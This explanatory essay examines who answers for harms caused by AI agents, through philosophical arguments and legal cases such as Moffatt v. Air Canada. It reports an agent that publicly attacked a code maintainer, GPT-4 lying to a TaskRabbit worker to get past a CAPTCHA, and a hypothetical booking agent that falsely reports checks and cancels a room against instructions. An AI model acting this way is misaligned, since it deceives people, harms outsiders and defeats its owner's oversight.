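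The owner can remove the agent in a minute by revoking its card and login, but outsiders cannot. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib. After he rejected some code from an AI agent, it published a personal attack on him on its blog, and he could not switch the agent off. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

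Deterrence requires someone who foresees a loss and wants to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AIs without property have nothing to lose, and that the threat of losing property could deter them as it deters people and companies. The threat could also backfire. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered AI systems a form of company in which human shareholders are optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it (Pearson, 2026, *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*). Similarly, an agent that loses money for every missed check it admits has a motive to claim that it checked. The owner might get less trustworthy reports, with or without more careful work.

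Blame is the hardest to replace. Vallor and Vierkant describe blame between people as an exchange, in which the accused can explain himself or feel ashamed and the accuser owes him a fair hearing. In Schiavi's view, an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot apologise, ask forgiveness or repair the damage. Leibo and colleagues mention the argument that retribution can satisfy a human need for justice after a harm. The stranded customer might feel better if the firm switched off the agent in front of her, but that satisfaction would depend on her believing that she had punished somebody.

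Compensation needs only money, so an AI agent could in principle provide it if somebody gave it some.

### The digital peculium

Roman law treated slaves as property, but Romans used them in business because, as Özbay (2021) notes, they could think and had wills of their own. A master could let a slave trade with a fund, the *peculium*, as if it were the slave's own. According to Leibo and colleagues, the master's liability was limited to the value of the fund. They suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, which would be registered capital, much like money in escrow, or insurance to cover the damage an agent may do.

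The limit on liability matters a good deal, as illustrated by the invented figures used earlier for the travel firm. A failed trip costs the customer 500. On average, 8 of 20 trips fail if nobody checks the agent's work, and 2 fail if the owner checks it. Checking 20 bookings costs her 2,000 and earns her 1,200 from the extra trips that succeed. Suppose that she has put 1,500 into the agent's fund, that every stranded customer claims, and that failures match these averages exactly.

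| | Owner liable only up to the fund | Owner liable in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid if she doesn't check | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Claims paid if she checks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Saving on claims from checking | 500 | 3,000 |
| Her own gain from checking | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cost of checking | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Net result of checking | −300 | 2,200 |

When liability is limited to the fund, she doesn't check, and her customers recover only 1,500 of the 4,000 they lose. A larger fund would lead her to check, but someone would have to know how large it needs to be.

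A fund is more useful when added to the firm's ordinary liability, for instance if the firm goes bankrupt. Kovac (2021) warns that people and companies involved with AI may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, in which case liability law may fail to deter them or to insure their victims. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, found that Roman law also combined the fund with other remedies, to balance the interests of owners and of those who did business with their slaves.

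The Roman fund could also matter to the slave, who had a will of his own, whereas the travel firm's agent has no interest in how much money is in its account. That money can compensate customers, but the risk of losing it deters only the person who paid it in.

### Agents without an owner

Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with agents for which nobody can find an owner. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim, because ships can do immense harm while their owners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues likewise treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties from which a society can pick the useful ones. A court could then sanction an AI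 that has no right to vote, for example by seizing the registration it needs to do business.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a related proposal for an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents need computing power whatever their goals are, so a court that could confiscate an A-corp's resources would have some influence over the agents that run it.

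AI agents have no legal duties at present, so O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling them to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. AIs could have duties without being persons, and O'Keefe does not argue for making them persons. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to treat AI systems as non-personal agents and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals. Schiavi calls AI personhood "responsibility laundering" because it would let people blame the agent for what they had set in motion. He reports in Undark that states are already writing laws to prohibit AI personhood.

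Schiavi's objection is strong where an owner exists. The stranded customer can already pursue the travel firm, and she would be worse off if a court sent her to the agent's fund instead. Ownerless agents are a harder case. Leibo and colleagues doubt that a duty to name a human sponsor would be enough, because sponsors can die or hide. Yet their scheme works only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If that refusal can be enforced, they could also refuse to deal with an agent whose sponsor has died, which would stop many ownerless agents before they did any harm.

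### Agents that return under another name

A sanction against a particular agent is useful only if people can tell which agent it is. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split, merge and vanish at will, and that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances of several models. Suppose a registrar bans a booking agent, and its operator copies the instructions and memory to a new account and registers the copy under another name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", a new company set up to escape the liabilities of the old one. The customers can still claim whatever is in the old agent's fund, but the operator escapes the ban and any closer supervision that would have followed.

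People find it hard to shed an identity because they cannot easily change their bodies or their acquaintances. Leibo and colleagues consider how to create similar obstacles for AI agents. One approach relies on permanent identifiers. Operators would prove who they are and might post a deposit that they would forfeit after a violation, and the few companies that supply base models would check a register of sanctions before serving an agent. Another approach relies on relationships. A new agent would need a supervisor and an organisation to accept it, and both could face consequences if it caused harm. This would discourage people from helping a banned agent return, but it would also penalise some people for failures in which they had little part.

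Even a reliable identifier may single out the wrong target. It is right to punish only the clerk who cheats, even if a colleague had the same training. But two AI agents that run on the same model with the same instructions probably share any fault, so banning one would leave the fault in the other.

### Companies and employees with nothing to lose

Something may be accountable even if it cannot be punished like a person. A company feels no shame and cannot go to prison, yet Wells Fargo had to pay for the accounts its staff opened in secret. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do.

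But a company has money, and it has shareholders and employees who mind losing it. Coeckelbergh maintains that even when an organisation is a legal person, its responsibility can still be traced to human beings. Vallor and Vierkant find the same lack of vulnerability in companies and don't regard them as a success for accountability. In their example, which is close to the case of the missed ferry, a stranded airline passenger turns to the agent at the desk. A decade ago he could have called an operations number and argued on her behalf, but now he can do little more than point her to an app. He has feelings and a job to lose, and she has every reason to be angry, but both know that he had almost nothing to do with it. Being punishable is therefore not enough for accountability. The person who answers also needs some power over what happened or what happens next.

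A person can be accountable even when the prospect of punishment doesn't move him. Suppose a clerk is on his last day at the travel firm. He has a better job waiting, needs no reference and has no savings that anyone could claim, so no threat will make him more careful. If he skips the ferry check, the owner can still ask him why, and he will understand that she is entitled to an answer. If he shrugs, she and the customer have good reason to blame him.

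As with this clerk, threats don't move the AI agent, but its owner can still take away its card. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so on his version of the institutional view the agent may be accountable, at least to its owner. Kun wants sanctions to compel an unwilling actor to engage, and they cannot compel the agent. But the agent replies whenever its owner asks, and she can correct it without its consent, so she needs less compulsion than the barons did.

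Unlike the AI agent, the clerk can imagine the customer's evening on the quay and could have cared about it. On Shoemaker's theory, a clerk incapable of caring about anyone might still be answerable for his judgment but not accountable for his lack of regard. On the moral view, the AI agent cannot be accountable because it cannot care about the customer or her anger. Its indifference to punishment follows from the same incapacity.

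### What the agent can do and what its owner must do

The AI agent can provide most of the accountability its owner needs from day to day. It can report, answer questions, be corrected and lose its permissions, though the owner has to check what it tells her. The firm has to pay the customer, and someone who minds losing money or a good reputation needs a reason to prevent the next failure. A person also has to face the customer and her anger.

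Schiavi would make this division explicit. A publicly named person would authorise a defined range of actions, remain answerable even if the agent went beyond it, and be able to stop the agent at any time. Permission to "use email" would be too vague, so the owner would have to specify which kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purpose.

In a small travel firm, it is fairly easy to name someone who can answer for the AI agent. The owner chose the agent, gave it the card and can refund the customer, much as a doctor who built her own diagnostic system can answer to her patient. A large travel company could technically comply with a rule requiring a named person by naming someone in its call centre. The customer would then have someone to complain to, but that person might be as helpless as the airline's desk agent. To answer for the AI agent in any useful sense, the named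 person needs the authority to pay for the customer's hotel and to change what the agent is allowed to do.

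## Moral arguments for keeping responsibility with the person who delegates

The owner of the travel firm can refund the stranded customer and change the AI agent's permissions. It is less clear that she deserves blame, because she told the agent to check the ferry and it reported that it had. Philosophers have debated for two decades whether anyone deserves blame for harms like this, and what people owe the victims if nobody does.

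### The responsibility gap

According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), responsibility for a machine traditionally follows control over it. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and a person who operates it within that specification accepts responsibility for what happens. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is solely responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion.

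Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since it went into service. The error isn't an ordinary defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias doesn't think statistics help, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that this one will. He considers it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they couldn't sufficiently control, and unrealistic to expect society to give the machines up, so he concludes that there is a responsibility gap.

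Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it is immoral to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. The army could punish the officer who sent the aircraft, but that would be unfair because the officer didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy to escape his commander's control but too little to be responsible himself.

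The general argument has four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts, or should have known them.
2. Some AI systems cause harms over which no developer, deployer or user had such control and knowledge.
3. The AI system is not a moral agent, so it can't deserve blame either.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for these harms.

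If all four are true, somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is. *Instrumental Robots* describes the gap in much the same way.

Sparrow exempts many machines from his argument. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its actions can't always be predicted, he accepts that the officer who uses it may be like one who fires long-range artillery. That officer takes the risk that a shell will land off target and is responsible if it does. The responsibility gap arises only when the weapon really chooses its own targets. The travel firm's agent is unpredictable, but it probably didn't skip the timetable to serve ends of its own. If it didn't, the owner is responsible under Sparrow's comparison with artillery.

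Much also depends on what "responsible" means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who can deserve punishment, while other writers mean a duty to explain and justify what one did. Showing that no one deserves blame doesn't show that no one has that duty or a duty to repair the harm, since an owner who deserves no blame could still owe the customer an explanation and a refund.

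### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard disagrees with both the pessimists, who want to cut back or halt AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who propose ways to bridge it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for a harm traces back to some human, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is an appropriate target of blame, and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

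The second half of Tigard's dilemma works well for lightning, since nobody speaks of a responsibility gap when lightning sets fire to a barn. Matthias treats some machine accidents the same way. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. The case of the customer on the quay is different because somebody decided to let a machine book her ferry and saved a clerk's wages by doing so. That gives her a reason to expect an answer from someone, as the fourth premise claims. The dilemma shows that the gap depends on this premise, but not that the premise is false.

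Peter Königs (2022) puts the burden on those who believe in a responsibility gap to specify more exactly when it occurs and to explain why it would matter. In the ferry case, it clearly matters if nobody pays for the hotel. But if the firm has paid, apologised and corrected the fault, and only a person to blame is missing, it is harder to see what the customer still lacks.

Vallor and Vierkant point out that imperfect knowledge and control don't by themselves remove a person's responsibility. Defenders of the principal's responsibility go further, arguing that she is responsible even if she had no control over the agent when it caused the harm. They give four different reasons for this.

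### Tracing the harm to the decision to delegate

A drunk driver who runs a red light may be unable to control the car, but people still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses a form of it to argue that responsibility for an AI system's harms traces back to the people who decided to delegate to it.

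Porter first has to show that using an AI system is delegation and not just the use of a tool. A washing machine's settings determine in advance what it will do, but the instructions to a learning system leave much open, so the system has to make selections that a person would otherwise have made. Porter finds three features in any handover of this kind: the principal starts the task, the proxy takes a human's place in carrying it out, and the principal authorises it to do so. Starting something is not enough, since a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But a proxy acts in the principal's name, so Porter concludes that the consequences are as attributable to the principal as if she had acted personally. Losing control of the details doesn't excuse her, because delegating means giving up that control.

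"Attributable" here means that the principal is open to moral appraisal and has to justify her decision. Blame requires more. On Porter's account, a principal who delegates to an AI system deserves blame for a resulting harm if at least one of these is true:

- she was negligent;
- the assessment of the risk left out moral questions, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit;
- her purpose was not good enough to justify the risk.

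Porter writes, "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility." In Porter's main example, a woman called Jacinta lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket. The striped shadows of trees make the car slow to detect a small child, and it hits and injures the child. Jacinta used the car on an approved road and wasn't clearly negligent. If she took it out mainly to enjoy her new car, Porter would blame her for the injury. If she chose it for its safety or to reduce pollution, she may escape blame, but she still has to answer for her decision.

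Tracing usually relies on foresight. The drunk driver can fairly be blamed for a crash because he could foresee it when he ordered his third whisky. Porter's principle goes further and applies even when nobody could have foreseen the harm at any point. Authorisation alone then has to justify the blame, but authorising somebody to do a task doesn't normally mean answering for everything he does in the course of it as if one had done it oneself.

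The standard for blame is also very strict. Suppose Jacinta had driven herself to the supermarket in an old car, for the fun of it and with great care, and had hit the child through sheer bad luck. Few people would blame her. Porter replies that delegating to a machine imposes a different kind of risk. The victim may suffer more from being hurt by a machine, the principal has less control, the machine makes mistakes that a person would not, and the same fault may exist in every copy of the system. These are good reasons to take more care before delegating, but weaker reasons to blame someone who has taken that care. Porter's argument is therefore more convincing about the duty to explain than about blame.

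### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, looks for responsibility in the act of switching the system on. He begins with an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to a server and a browser. GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. The experimenters had given it suggestions but had not told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether the lie was an action of the machine.

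Calderonio's answer relies on a thought experiment about a car factory that runs without people, except for someone who must press a start button for each production cycle. In the first scenario, everything goes to plan, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the car. In the second, a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this. They executed a program that made them adaptable from the beginning, and they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

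He considers several objections:

- *The factory makes only cars, whereas AI can do many things.* A factory that could make any object would still need someone to start it and tell it what to make.
- *People respond to triggers too.* An alarm clock wakes a person up, but she can choose to stay in bed. Once someone has started the factory, it can only finish the cycle or fail.
- *A programmer could make the system refuse orders at random.* Such a refusal would carry out the programmer's will, because the machine has none of its own.
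- *A system with abilities that nobody programmed is like a child who has grown up.* A grown child acts without its parents, but the system continues to need activation and input.

Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's officer. The officer chose whether to activate the weapon, knew it would then operate by itself, and could foresee that it might make errors. Calderonio thinks that the officer therefore had control and knowledge at the relevant time, and that we can blame him.

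Porter and Calderonio reach similar conclusions but disagree about whether the principal delegates at all. Porter holds that she does, and that responsibility stays with her because delegation works that way. Calderonio holds that delegation between people normally transfers responsibility, because the person who accepts a task becomes responsible for carrying it out. On this view, a program can't accept or refuse a task, so starting it is mere activation and transfers no responsibility. The travel firm's agent may well decline some requests, but on Calderonio's view it is then executing criteria its makers gave it.

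The argument's weakness is that a necessary cause need not be blameworthy. The harm would also not have happened if the customer had stayed at home. Someone who presses a start button controls whether the factory runs, but not necessarily how. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to attribute the altered car entirely to a person who could neither foresee nor control the alteration. This is hard to reconcile with blaming the officer, unless it is enough to foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing which ones.

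An owner can be almost certain that her agent will make an error without knowing when. Suppose the firm's agent randomly skips a check in one booking out of 200 and makes 1,000 bookings a year. The chance that it skips none is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the owner can be more than 99 per cent sure that it will skip at least one this year. Statistics guarantee nothing about a particular case, which is why Matthias dismissed them, but people expect drivers and surgeons to take precautions without such guarantees. The owner therefore knows enough to be responsible for her precautions. If she took all the reasonable ones, however, this knowledge gives no further reason to blame her. It also covers only the kinds of error she has reason to expect.

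The longer an agent runs, the less the act of starting it matters to its owner's responsibility. An owner who starts the agent separately for each of 1,000 bookings a year makes 1,000 decisions. If she switches it on in January and it handles every request by itself, the last relevant human decision before a failure in November may be ten months old. Her failure to supervise the agent in the meantime would then be a better reason to blame her than her decision to switch it on.

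### The AI agent as a surrogate

Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers compare computer systems to human surrogates such as lawyers and accountants, who pursue a client's interests. An accountant also has interests of her own outside the job, but a computer system has only the interests that people assign to it. On this view, responsibility for what the travel firm's agent does depends on whose interests it was serving.

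Human surrogates remain responsible for some of what they do, which complicates the comparison. Porter discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a lawyer evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing the tenant will become homeless. Kamm holds the landlord alone morally responsible for the homelessness, and thinks it can be permissible for the lawyer to do for him what would be wrong for him to do himself. Jeff McMahan replies that a lawyer can't make a wrong act permissible by doing it for a client. Her contract gives her a reason to evict the tenant, but perhaps not a strong enough one, and she can resign. Porter agrees with McMahan and concludes that the landlord and the lawyer share the responsibility.

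An AI agent can't take a lawyer's share of the blame, and that share doesn't automatically pass to the principal. Suppose a landlord's lawyer forges a tenant's signature without the landlord's knowledge. The lawyer deserves blame for the forgery, and the landlord, who had no reason to suspect it, does not. If an AI agent forges the signature instead, the landlord is no more to blame than before, so there is less blame overall.

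The argument gives stronger support to a duty to repair. A landlord who benefits from a surrogate's work has some obligation to pay for the damage it does, whoever is to blame. Porter cites a similar idea from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that a person who seeks gain must bear the risks that come with it. The travel firm saves a clerk's wages on every booking, so it is fair for the firm to pay when a booking goes wrong.

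Assigning responsibility according to whose interests the agent serves can also shift it away from the firm. If the provider has set up the agent to prefer hotels that pay the provider a commission, the agent acts as the provider's surrogate when it picks one of them. The firm gains nothing from that choice, and the provider has the stronger duty to put right any harm that results.

### Responsibility without fault

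A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window will usually apologise and pay for the glass, even if she was watching the child as well as anyone could. Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that the people who build autonomous systems should similarly take responsibility for what the systems do. On Goetze's account, these builders are morally entangled with their systems, which obliges them to respond to harms they did not culpably cause.

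Goetze writes about computing professionals, but the idea applies at least as well to the owner of the travel firm. She gave the agent its login and its task, and it makes bookings in the firm's name. Sparrow had used the example of parents to argue the opposite, saying that nobody holds them responsible once their children have left their care, but Calderonio notes that an AI system never fully leaves the care of its users.

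Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defends "strict moral answerability", under which a person is answerable for a harm, even without fault, if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harms of that type. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Like every driver, he had an obligation to avoid accidents, and he did all that it required. Kiener still thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer from him. The driver should acknowledge his part, describe the precautions he took and assure them that he meant no harm. The answer can be short, and sometimes an apology is enough.

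Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to do the next best thing, which is to take them tomorrow, make it up to them, or at least apologise. Similarly, the lorry driver's obligation to protect pedestrians becomes an obligation to answer to the family. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time.

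Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about how he judged his reasons. One could also say that the driver should speak to the parents out of decency rather than responsibility. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive. He presents it as the best explanation of why the driver owes the parents something that a passer-by does not, and it is persuasive on that point.

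On this account, an owner can also become blameworthy after the accident. An owner who did nothing wrong beforehand does not deserve blame for the accident itself, but she does deserve blame if the customer phones from the quay and she replies that the computer did it.

### Three versions of the booking

The arguments lead to different conclusions when the details of the travel firm's case change. In the first version, the owner has seen the agent skip timetable checks on earlier bookings and done nothing about it. The agent then skips the ferry check, and the customer is stranded.

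In the second case, the owner has tested the agent on several hundred old bookings, blocked payment until the record shows that the agent has opened the timetable, and asked a clerk to read a sample of the records. The agent opens the right page, but an odd combination of layout and dates that nobody had seen before makes it read the winter timetable as the summer one.

In the third case, the owner's instructions prohibit the agent from cancelling any existing booking without her approval. The agent finds a cheaper hotel on the island and cancels the customer's room before securing a new one, but the cheaper hotel is full. The customer arrives on the island with nowhere to stay.

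| Argument | Foreseeable error | Unforeseeable error | Act against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to delegate (Porter) | Blame and a duty to explain | A duty to explain, and blame if the purpose didn't justify the risk | As for an unforeseeable error, unless the owner was negligent |
| Start button (Calderonio) | Blame | Blame, if it is enough to know that errors happen | Blame on the same condition |
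| Surrogate (Johnson and Powers) | A duty to repair | A duty to repair | A weaker duty to repair |
| Responsibility without fault (Goetze, Kiener) | Duties to explain and repair | Duties to explain and repair | Duties to explain and repair |

The foreseeable error leaves no responsibility gap. The owner knew what might happen and could have prevented it, so she meets even Matthias's conditions for responsibility. The false report "all connections checked" doesn't excuse her, because she already had reason to distrust it.

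Porter's verdict on the unforeseeable error depends on why the firm uses the agent. If the firm uses it because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, and customers benefit, the owner is not to blame. If the firm only wanted to save money, she probably is. Yet she takes the same precautions in both cases, and the customer is just as stranded. Her motive may be a reason to think less of her in general, but it seems a poor reason to blame her for a misread timetable. Calderonio's argument has a similar difficulty, because the owner has already done everything that expecting errors in general could have prompted her to do. She is not to blame for this error, and she should say so when she explains what happened.

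The firm should still at least return the customer's money and pay for the hotel, because she paid for a trip it didn't provide. People who paid nothing are a harder case. Suppose her cousin on the island gave up an evening's wages to meet the boat. He had no agreement with the firm, but Honoré's principle supports his claim, because the firm took the risk for its own gain and part of the loss fell on him. Kiener's account entitles him to an explanation only if the firm had an obligation to guard against this kind of loss, which is less obvious for lost wages than for a pedestrian's life.

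Porter accepts that a human proxy who deliberately goes beyond his mandate shares the responsibility. If a clerk had cancelled the hotel room in deliberate breach of his instructions, the owner could fairly direct much of the customer's anger at him. An AI agent can't take a share, so Porter leaves the responsibility with the human principals. Whether the owner deserves blame depends on how she gave the order. If she wrote "never cancel a booking" but gave the agent a login that could cancel bookings, when she could have withheld that ability, she was careless if she knew that agents sometimes ignore instructions. If the provider had assured her that the software blocked cancellations, and it didn't, the blame belongs mainly with the provider.

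The surrogate argument is weakest in this version, because someone who acts against a client's orders is to that extent not serving the client. But the agent was looking for a cheaper room, which is the kind of thing the firm wanted. The firm would have kept the benefit if the plan had worked, so it can't fairly disown the result just because the plan failed.

### Users who cannot inspect the system

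All four arguments can seem unfair to the owner, because a customer doesn't answer for faults in the seller's equipment. She can't look inside the model, may not know what instructions the provider has added, and has to take the provider's advertising largely on trust.

Porter replies that the owner is not the only principal. The decision to delegate to an AI system takes place on three levels. Engineers set the system's goals, choose its data, test it and confirm that it is ready. Regulators, where there are any, decide how much risk to accept. The user hands over a particular task. The system acts for the user, but how it acts reflects the engineers' decisions. Each principal answers for her own part. In the case of the injured child, the engineers deserve blame if they failed to test the sensors in broken sunlight, which is fairly common, and the regulators deserve blame if they accepted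 more risk than the benefits warranted. Jacinta can rely on their assurances to a large extent.

Under the same division, the principals also have duties to one another. Engineers and regulators have to give users accurate, understandable information about what the system can't do, and users have to stay within those limits. The travel firm's owner would be at fault if the provider had warned her not to use the agent for ferries and she used it for them anyway.

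If responsibility were spread across everyone involved, the injured child's mother might have nobody in particular to turn to. Porter therefore restricts it to those who make the final relevant decision at each level, and suggests that they should have to name themselves and document their reasons. Where an organisation makes delegation a policy, the principal may be the person who set the policy rather than the one who hands over the task. If the owner of the travel firm tells his clerk to use the agent, the clerk who types in the customer's request is not the principal. Some principals may also bear more responsibility than others, which Porter would decide case by case.

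Sharing responsibility does not necessarily reduce anyone's part. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. In one of his examples, a car's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Either alone would have been harmless, but together they cause a crash. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it, though the strength of their obligations may vary. By the same reasoning, the owner of the travel firm still has to answer to the customer after naming the provider, though she can explain what the provider told her and what she did to check it.

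Porter's reply depends on the other principals doing their part. A firm may buy a booking agent that no regulator has examined, and the provider may refuse to explain a failure. The firm's owner then has to give the customer an account that she can't complete. Porter also assumes that each principal delegates voluntarily, but acknowledges that people may one day be unable to avoid using such systems. If the ferry company accepts bookings only from a particular agent, a firm that has to use that agent has little choice and should bear less of any blame.

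The unfairness mostly concerns blame, and nobody condemns the owner by having her pay for the customer's hotel. The payment gives her an incentive to check the agent's work. It is also a cost of a business from which she profits, and she can cover it with insurance or slightly higher prices. This defence is weaker for a private person whose agent does £100,000 worth of damage to a stranger while looking for a cheap flight, because he stood to gain perhaps £30. On Honoré's principle, the provider should pay most of the bill, since it earns money from every copy of the agent and can spread the loss over all its customers.

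## How the law assigns an AI agent's acts to a person or firm

A customer who wants someone to pay her hotel bill can't sue the AI agent, because it is not a legal person. She has to connect what the agent did to a person or firm that a court can order to pay. She can argue that the act was the firm's own, that the firm is liable for someone else's wrong, that the firm chose or supervised the agent carelessly, or that the software was defective. Each argument requires different proof.

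### Authority, and why a program is not an agent in law

When a human agent makes a contract for someone else (the principal), agency law determines whether the contract binds the principal. The agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give him good reason to believe that she wants him to make the contract. He has apparent authority if something the principal did leads the other party to reasonably believe that he may act for her.

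Suppose the travel firm's owner tells a new clerk never to pay more than £150 a night for a room, and the clerk books one for £180 at a hotel that has dealt with the firm's clerks for years. The clerk has no actual authority for this, but the hotel can hold the firm to the booking because the firm gave him a job that normally includes such authority. If a stranger had phoned the hotel pretending to work for the firm, the hotel would have no claim against the firm, which did nothing to make the hotel believe him. The hotel could sue the stranger, because someone who claims to act for another normally vouches for his own authority.

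In the United States, these rules don't apply directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship that two persons agree to. Under its commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even unexpectedly, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument.

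The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it at the time. The act's official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind.

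This rule often protects outsiders better than agency law would. If the firm's AI agent books the room for £180, the hotel doesn't have to show that it reasonably believed in the agent's authority, and the owner can't get out of the booking by pointing to her instructions. Under the American rule, the deal that Meta's Muse struck over Matt Robb's keyboard would be Robb's own, though he learned of it only afterwards. Ordinary contract law still protects users from some errors. If the agent orders 400 rooms for a party of four and the hotel realises this must be a mistake, the hotel can't hold the firm to the order.

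### Statements that count as the firm's own

If the program is a tool, the customer can sue as if the firm had made the booking by hand. To claim in contract, she has to show what the firm promised and that it failed to deliver. If the firm promised a working connection, how careful it was doesn't matter. If it promised only to take reasonable care in arranging one, she has to prove that it was careless.

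A customer can also sue over a false statement. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out such applications. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and got no refund.

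The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

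Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the damages came to C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada hardly defended itself. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but didn't have to consider what careful testing of a chatbot would involve. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools, which leaves room for a better-prepared defendant to argue that a learning system is different.

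A German medical practice that offers cosmetic treatments made that argument in a case that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided on 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, has published the judgment. The practice's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither had any specialist qualification, but when someone asked the chatbot on the practice's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes. In reply to further questions, it gave the doctors two other specialist titles, neither of which exists.

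The practice replied that the chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided its answers. It also said that an outside company had trained the chatbot only on the practice's own material, which contained no such error, and that nobody could have foreseen the false answers.

The court rejected both arguments. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held that a company acts when its software assembles contracts from users' answers, even though no human decides anything in the individual case. The practice had likewise decided to use the chatbot and set its limits. The court was convinced that the practice had enough control over the chatbot because, after the association complained, it easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The chatbot was therefore a technical means of communication, not a third party.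 The court added that the practice would have lost even under the more lenient rules for harm by third parties, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and a careful business would have expected the chatbot to make up an answer.

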